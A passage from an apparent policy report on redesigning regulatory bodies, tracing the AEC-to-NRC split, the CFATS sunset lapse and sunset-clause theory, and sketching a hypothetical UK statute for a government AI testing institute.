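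Loss of trust in the Atomic Energy Commission had created a case for splitting it, but it was the energy crisis that prompted the split. President Nixon wanted one agency for research on all kinds of energy. The commission's laboratories were the obvious base for that agency, but a nuclear regulator did not belong in it. The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed in October 1974, abolished the commission. Its weapons work, laboratories and reactor development went to a new research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

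### What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited

The new regulator began with the old one's staff. Its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner, and another of the first five members, Marcus Rowden, had been the AEC's general counsel. Existing licences, regulations and orders stayed in force, as did the 1954 legal test that a reactor must provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety. The licensing boards and the advisory committee on reactor safety also continued. Only the commission was clearly different. It had five members on staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party, and no duty to promote nuclear power.

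The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 gave evidence of how much this separation had changed. A valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the NRC paid too much attention to equipment and large pipe breaks, and too little to operators and smaller faults. It also concluded that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. This is about as close as the older cases come to direct evidence of an inherited habit, four years after the law had removed the reason for it.

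After the Three Mile Island accident, Kemeny's commission wanted a single administrator to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners. President Carter kept the five commissioners and strengthened the chairman's powers. The accident mostly changed what the agency's staff did, and they gave more attention to operator training, control rooms and emergency plans.

The NRC's inherited outlook eventually changed. By the 2010s the usual complaint was that the agency was too cautious and too slow, the opposite of Kemeny's. But the NRC left the AEC's technical rules largely in place while reactor technology changed. The AEC had written them for large light-water reactors, the design that Cowan thought had won partly by accident, so developers of other types had to seek exemptions or adapt their plans to requirements that made little sense for them. In 2019 Congress gave the NRC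 until the end of 2027 to write rules that any design could use.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. It also cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and gave the NRC more freedom in hiring and pay. In January 2025 the commission adopted a new statement that includes "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. Congress had moved the regulator some way back towards the old duty to promote the industry, though it had not restored that duty.

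President Trump went much further in an executive order of May 2025. The order set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and required the NRC to decide within 18 months on an application for a new reactor. It also told the commission to reconsider its approach to low doses of radiation, reduce its advisory committee's role to the legal minimum, and rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. The following month Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, despite the fixed terms that Congress had written into law in 1974.

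Another order issued the same day expanded the Department of Energy's authorisation of test reactors, and the NRC had to create a faster route for designs the department had already tested. A department that exists partly to develop nuclear power can therefore approve some reactors before the independent regulator considers them. This restores, on a smaller scale, the combination of developing and regulating nuclear power that Congress broke up in 1974.

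The history resembles the reactive sequence Mahoney described. Distrust of a regulator that promoted its industry led to a regulator whose main purpose was safety, and complaints about that regulator's caution then led politicians to make it more accommodating.

### Sorting the redesigns

The four kinds of gradual change fit these cases unevenly, partly because a legislature can replace an organisation and keep its rules.

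| Redesign | Trigger | Kind of change | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio commission to FCC, 1934 | Roosevelt's wish to combine communications powers | Displacement of the body; layering of telephone duties | Licences, public-interest test, channel classes |
| Manhattan Project to AEC, 1947 | End of the war | Displacement of the body | Laboratories and contractors |
| NACA to NASA, 1958 | Sputnik | Displacement of the body; conversion of its laboratories | Staff and sites |
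| AEC to NRC, 1975 | Energy crisis, after a loss of trust | Displacement of the body | Regulatory staff, rules, licences |
| British genetic manipulation group, 1984 | Move into industry; lower estimates of risk | Displacement of the body | Hazard groups and guidance |
| Interim Licensing Authority to HFEA, 1991 | Warnock's plan and the threat of a ban | Displacement of the body | Licensing and the 14-day limit |
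| OTA, 1995 | New majority in Congress | Drift, brought about deliberately | The statute |
| US recombinant DNA committee, 2019 | Overlap with the FDA | Conversion, then closure | Containment levels, local committees |
| NRC, 2024–26 | Demand for new reactors; a new president | Layering by Congress; conversion by the president | Licensing and the 1954 safety test |
| UK institute, 2025–26 | Ministers' security priorities; a new prime minister | Modest conversion, then a change of host | Staff, testing, voluntary access |
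| US center, 2025–26 | A new president | Conversion, then drift | Testing and its place in NIST |
| EU AI Office, 2026 | Campaign to simplify the AI Act | Layering | Place inside the Commission |

Some of these labels are debatable. The OTA's closure counts as drift because Congress removed its funding but left the law unchanged, although drift usually suggests neglect and Congress acted deliberately. The US center drifted in a similar way in the summer of 2026. Its written mission hardly changed, but other officials made the decisions that its tests might have informed. The UK institute's move to the Cabinet Office changed no rules, so none of the four labels fits it well.

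Names, mission statements, reporting lines and, more surprisingly, leadership proved easiest to change. Congress replaced the leadership of atomic energy twice in three decades without interrupting the work underneath. The hardest features to change were those that outsiders had invested around. Radio networks had built their businesses on the channel classes, universities had built laboratories to the containment levels, and utilities had built reactors to the AEC's rules. A reorganisation can move a regulator's staff in a day, but a reactor's owner cannot rebuild it to suit a new rulebook. AI developers have made few comparable investments so far, except possibly the companies that have arranged their risk management around the European code of practice.

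Poor performance alone seldom led to a redesign. Elections, wars, foreign rivals and energy shortages triggered most of them, often years after critics had identified the fault. Officials had known about the AEC's conflict of interest since at least 1956. The two genetic engineering committees are the main exceptions, since experts had concluded that the risks were smaller or that another agency already covered them. Britain's Food Standards Agency had a more direct trigger. It opened in 2000 after a decade of food scares had discredited a ministry that both promoted farming and policed food safety, and Greasley and Hanretty describe how the new agency took over the policing. Ten years later a new government considered abolishing it, then settled for taking away its work on labelling.

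## Legal devices that keep later redesign possible

Critics had identified the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest by 1956, but Congress did not split the agency until 1974. The law did not require Congress to act sooner. Legislators can create such a requirement when they set up a body, by giving the law an end date or ordering a review. They can also let ministers change parts of the law later, or divide the work among several bodies so that one can change without disturbing the others.

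### Sunset clauses and the theory of temporary law

Unlike a permanent law, a law with a sunset clause ends if legislators do nothing. Gersen (2007) argued in *Temporary Legislation* that this difference matters because passing any law takes so much effort. The idea goes back at least to the Federalist Papers, where Alexander Hamilton defended the American constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force Congress to debate regularly whether to keep an army and to vote on the question in public.

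Gersen thought temporary laws were best suited to newly recognised risks, where the first decision is likely to be wrong. Legislators can use what they have learnt when they decide again a few years later, and public alarm has had time to fade. An agency that needs renewal is also less likely to stray from what the legislature intended, but later legislators can more easily undo the original bargain.

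He also expected companies to be more honest with legislators they would have to face again. His case study, a 2002 law that made the US government share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years, did not support this. Insurers had argued that terrorism was unlike other disasters, although they had long sought similar help with earthquakes and hurricanes. Congress renewed the scheme anyway, with a somewhat higher threshold for payment and another end date. Kysar (2011), a critic of temporary laws, doubted that they tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility.

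An end date makes a law worth less to the people who rely on it. In Gersen's model, a permanent benefit of *v* a year is worth *v*/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight people give to a benefit that arrives a year later. If δ is 0.9, a permanent law is worth 10*v* and a five-year law about 4.1*v*. The gap narrows when people expect renewal. If the chance of renewal every five years is *p*, the five-year law is worth 4.1*v*/(1 − 0.59*p*), where 0.59 is 0.9 to the fifth power. That is 8.7*v* if renewal is 90 per cent likely and 5.8*v* if it is 50 per cent likely. An AI developer could reason this way when deciding whether to build a secure connection for government testers. A sunset clause would hardly deter it if renewal looked routine, but would matter a great deal if renewal looked doubtful.

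Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, suggest that temporary law can also be a way out of lock-in. In their example, 95 per cent of a city's restaurants allow smoking, but 10 per cent would be equally stable with the same customers and owners. The city bans smoking in all restaurants for two years. When the ban ends, the share allowing smoking rises from zero to 10 per cent and stops there. A permanent licensing scheme could reach 10 per cent directly, but only if officials knew the right number in advance. If the share instead climbs back to 95 per cent, the city learns that lock-in was not the cause of the high share.

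A temporary rule can therefore have permanent effects, so a sunset clause does not always keep every option open. Ayres (2014), in a reply, accepted that temporary laws could dislodge a settled pattern only in limited circumstances. During Stockholm's seven-month trial of a congestion charge in 2006, for example, traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth. It mostly returned afterwards, but residents had seen the effect and voted to bring the charge back.

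A government could apply the same test to AI by requiring developers to submit models for evaluation for a few years and then letting the requirement lapse. If companies kept submitting models, the requirement had overcome a problem of coordination or habit, but if they stopped, only a lasting requirement would work.

### The chemical-security programme

The American rules on security at chemical plants expired under a sunset clause after repeated extensions. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* (2023) recounts that Congress first authorised the standards in 2006, through a clause in a budget act, for three years. Congress then extended the programme through yearly budget laws until 2014, when it passed a separate four-year act, and more extensions followed.

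By 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each of these high-risk facilities needed a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer systems. Inspectors checked the plans and could order corrections. CISA also compared the names of workers and visitors with the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see.

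In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul objected that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated other agencies' work. An official review in 2021 had partly supported him, finding overlaps with six other federal programmes but also gaps between them. The Senate left for its summer recess without passing the bill, and the programme ended on 28 July. It had been renewed four times before with support from both parties, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*.

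Inspections stopped at once. Four months later Murray (2023), then CISA's head of chemical security, reported in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that inspectors had been making 160 visits a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them. In remarks reported by 3E, a compliance services company, she said that after six months they had missed over 900 inspections and were closer to a year behind. Murray also argued that the watchlist checks would probably have caught somebody in the first four months. The programme had found 13 people in about 500,000, and CISA would have checked about 36,000 names in those months, so the chance of at least one match was roughly 60 per cent.

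The staff did not leave immediately. About 100 inspectors moved to ChemLock, CISA's voluntary advice service, though their union's vice president told Bloomberg Government (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*) that he was unsure they would all keep their jobs. According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditor, GAO, 214 people still worked on chemical security in September 2024, filling 96 per cent of the authorised posts, but a year later the number had fallen to 52.

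CISA as a whole shrank by a third, from about 3,300 employees to 2,200, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026), so the lapse was not the only cause. But the chemical staff shrank by three-quarters, and Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, quoted a budget proposal that cited the sunset in proposing to cut 178 posts and $40 million. The lapse seems to have made the chemical staff's jobs harder to defend when cuts came.

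Representatives of six companies and three trade associations told GAO that trust in CISA had eroded as experienced staff left, and that plant owners no longer knew whom to call. At one plant, a campfire had once spread to the perimeter fence, and the company's CISA contact had quickly brought in the police, the fire service and the railway that owned the land next door. GAO does not treat the nine interviews as representative.

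CISA's voluntary service, ChemLock, did not replace the lost programme. CISA expanded ChemLock after the lapse, then cut most of its on-site assessments in 2025. The Congressional Research Service had warned that CISA's voluntary work was hard to separate from its legal powers, because CISA based some of its voluntary advice on incident reports that plants were required to file.

Nobody knows how much less safe the plants became. By June 2026 CISA had not assessed the effects of the lapse, it could no longer collect inspection data, and the old data were not in a form that GAO could readily examine. Ginsburg and colleagues theorize that the end of a temporary law works like an experiment, but in this case officials lost the means of measuring the result on the day the law lapsed. Congress could restore the legal authority with a short act, but CISA would have to rebuild most of the staff,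 records and contacts.

### Sunset reviews in the American states

The chemical programme lapsed without any formal judgement on its merits. American states tried to avoid this by combining end dates with reviews, so that an agency would close on a fixed date unless legislators examined its work and renewed it. The first state passed a general sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed.

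The movement faded quickly. Gersen reports that the reviews took up a great deal of agencies' and committees' time and had uncertain benefits. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded in 1982 that the reviews had removed only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. A more favourable study found that Tennessee legislators reviewed agencies more often.

Texas has kept its sunset system, which sets end dates for most agencies, since 1977. A commission of legislators and members of the public, with its own staff, reviews most agencies about every twelve years and proposes changes in a bill that also renews the agency. Dozens of agencies have been closed or merged, but reviewed agencies usually continue in revised form. Legislators can still use an end date as leverage in unrelated disputes. In 2017 the Texas legislature adjourned without renewing the state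 medical board after a dispute over other bills, including one on public toilets, and the governor had to call a special session.

The state record modestly supports sunset clauses. The forced review seems more useful than the threat of closure, and preparing it requires permanent staff.

### Scheduled reviews

A legislature can require a review of an oversight body without setting a date for the body to expire. The law names a reviewer, a deadline and the questions to answer, and the body continues whatever the report concludes. This avoids accidental closure, but legislators can ignore the report. The choice of reviewer also matters because an institution may be reviewing part of itself, as the European Commission will when it evaluates its AI Office.

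A stronger version obliges the regulator to act on the review. Since 1998 the FCC has had to review its rules on telecommunications companies every two years and drop those that competition has made unnecessary. Congress imposed a similar duty for the limits on how many broadcast stations one company may own, and later changed the interval to four years. When the FCC relaxed those limits in 2003, opponents sued, and the litigation lasted until a Supreme Court decision in 2021. The duty gave supporters and opponents of the limits repeated chances to go to court, and companies spent years unsure which limits would apply.

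### Periodic reauthorisation

Some laws leave a body in place but make one of its powers, or its permission to spend, expire every few years. The oldest surviving example is the law on discipline in the British army, which Parliament has had to renew regularly since 1689 and now renews with a new act about every five years. Nobody expects Parliament to refuse, so the renewal is mostly a chance to amend the law.

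Renewal is much less dependable in Congress. A 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Senator Paul has refused to support a long-term renewal unless it includes a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A temporary measure keeps the protection in force only until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). In September a temporary budget law also extended the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees under the main chemicals law (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

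The House bill's limits on how governments may use information from AI companies resemble the protection in the cyber law. If such limits could expire every few weeks, companies would probably withhold their most sensitive information.

### Changing functions by secondary legislation

An act can also let ministers change some of its contents through regulations, which Parliament approves in a single vote in each house. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, for example, listed the purposes for which researchers could use embryos but let ministers add to the list. In 2001 regulations added the study of serious diseases, which opened the way to stem-cell research. In 2015, under a power that Parliament had created in 2008, regulations allowed doctors to use a donor's healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, to prevent inherited disease. Parliament gave ministers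 no such power over the 14-day limit on embryo research, so changing it needs a new act.

This kind of flexibility shifts power to ministers, as the AI clause in the cyber bill would. A minister who can add a function may also be able to remove one that embarrasses the government. Drafters can limit this risk by letting ministers add functions easily but requiring an act, or at least a published report and a longer debate, to remove any.

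Congress cannot copy the British method exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law. It can instead commit to voting quickly on future proposals. Kysar's *Dynamic Legislation* (2019) examines such devices, some of which rule out a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority of senators block a bill.

### Separating testing from enforcement

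A legislature can make redesign easier by giving testing and enforcement to different bodies. In American aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules and penalises airlines. In the mid-1970s Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation without having to rebuild the FAA.

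Action can be slow when a board can only make recommendations. After a fuel-tank explosion destroyed a passenger jet in 1996, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended measures that December to reduce flammable vapour in tanks, but the FAA did not issue a final rule until 2008. The law requires the Transportation Secretary to answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, but the answer can be a refusal. Even this weak duty would have helped in June 2026, when officials restricted Anthropic's models with little apparent use of the US center's tests.

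Supporters of separation also argue that companies speak more freely to testers who cannot punish them. The chemical programme casts some doubt on this, because company representatives told GAO that they had discussed their weaknesses candidly with CISA staff, without fear of penalties, even though the agency had enforcement powers. Knowing particular officials for a long time may matter as much as the legal arrangement.

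### The case against a body that may vanish

Opponents of temporary bodies argue that a specialist who can earn far more at an AI company has little reason to join an office that may close in three years. This matters less for the UK institute, where many specialists already come for about two years, but the permanent staff who train them would still need some job security. Planning also becomes harder. Murray explained that CISA had favoured long renewals because companies could then budget for security years ahead.

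An end date may also make an oversight body timid, because a company that dislikes it may need only to delay the renewal vote rather than assemble a majority for repeal. With a five-year limit, a new body would also face that vote at about the age when Carpenter and Lewis found American agencies most likely to close.

The recent American cases support only part of this argument. The need for renewal did give opponents leverage, which even a 409 to 1 House vote for renewal could not overcome. But the regulated companies mostly wanted renewal. Chemical distributors complained that Congress had left plants "on their own", and industry is now lobbying to save the cyber law. Companies that have adapted to a set of rules may prefer them to uncertainty. AI developers might behave the same way after a few years, although they could also use a renewal to ask for weaker tests.

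These costs depend heavily on what expires and how hard it is to renew. Accidental lapses are less likely in Britain than in the United States, because a British government with a majority controls most parliamentary time, so a sunset clause that is tolerable there could be reckless in the American system.

### Early codification or waiting

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a dilemma that fits AI well. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but do not know which changes it needs. By the time they know, change has become expensive.

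The case for waiting is that legislators in 2023 would have had little idea what to put in a law. A law passed then might have focused on chatbots and neglected agents that act on their own, or set a threshold that developers soon exceeded. The American genetic engineering guidelines kept the wrong scope for half a century even though they were not a statute. Gersen's argument also favours caution, since a second decision is most valuable when the first is likely to be wrong.

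But waiting narrows Parliament's choices, because what the UK institute has built becomes harder to replace over time. Legislators can also correct an early law, as the European Union did with its AI Act in 2026, although those changes mostly enlarged the existing office.

A single date for the whole law is therefore the wrong choice. Legislators can be fairly confident that governments will need their own AI testers in ten years, so they have good reason to codify that early. They can be much less confident about which risks the testers should study, which companies the law should cover, or which department should host them. An early law could establish the testers and make the other decisions easy to revisit.

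### An imagined statute for an AI testing body

Suppose that Parliament decided to codify the UK institute in 2027. An act using these devices might contain eight main clauses.

| Clause | Provision | Fixed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | A public body tests advanced AI, with no end date | The state has its own testers | Name and host, by regulations |
| 2. Staff and money | Specialists outside ordinary pay rules; a published five-year budget plan | Freedom to recruit | Numbers and yearly funding |
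| 3. Subjects | A list of risks to test, with a full reconsideration every three years | Duty to test and to explain omissions | The list, by regulations |
| 4. Access | The largest developers must provide their strongest models, including those used only internally | A legal right for five years | Which developers count; whether the duty continues |
| 5. Information | Limits on using companies' information against them, except evidence of serious danger | Protection for information already given | Terms for later information |
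| 6. Enforcement | A separate regulator must reply publicly to serious findings within 30 days | The division of work and the duty to reply | Which regulator, and its penalties |
| 7. Records | Results must stay readable and pass to any successor | A continuous record | Software and test methods |
| 8. Review | Outsiders report in the fourth year | Date, reviewer and questions | Parliament's response |

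Clause 1 has no sunset because a lapse can quickly put staff and records at risk, as happened with the chemical programme. Ministers could still move the institute between departments after a vote in both houses, which is harder than Burnham's transfer of July 2026 but much easier than passing a new act. The clause would write into law the assumption that testing belongs inside government, so a later Parliament that preferred private testers would have to repeal it.

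Clause 2 would make the institute's temporary hiring exceptions permanent. The act should not cap the number of specialists, since a cap that looks generous in 2027 could be too low within a few years. Parliament would still vote on the institute's funding each year, so the clause could not prevent it from being defunded, as the US Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

Under clause 3, ministers could add a risk quickly but would need a longer procedure to remove one. The review every three years would have to start with the risks the institute does not test, because its specialists are likely to favour the subjects they know.

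Only the access duty in clause 4 has a sunset. Both houses could renew it by a simple vote, without a new act, and it would run for another year if they failed to vote, so a crowded timetable could not end it by accident. If they deliberately let it lapse, the institute would survive and could see whether developers kept sharing models voluntarily. Like any British access law, the clause would have limited force over developers abroad.

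The protection in clause 5 should continue to cover anything a company disclosed before the access duty ended. Otherwise companies would become more guarded as the fifth year approached, when Parliament would most need to know how testing was going. This protection would be the hardest part of the act to undo, so the exception for serious danger needs careful drafting at the start.

Clause 6 would keep the institute out of decisions on fines and bans, so Parliament could replace the regulator without breaking up the testing team. But the clause would also make it difficult to combine the two later, even if the regulator proved slow. Clause 7 costs little and addresses the failure GAO found at CISA, where inspection records became unusable within three years.

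The review in clause 8 would reach Parliament a year before the vote on access. The reviewers would have to consider closing the institute, merging it with another body and moving it, which the institute would have little reason to consider if it reviewed itself. They would also need the institute's unpublished results, and permission to publish enough of them for Parliament to judge the case.
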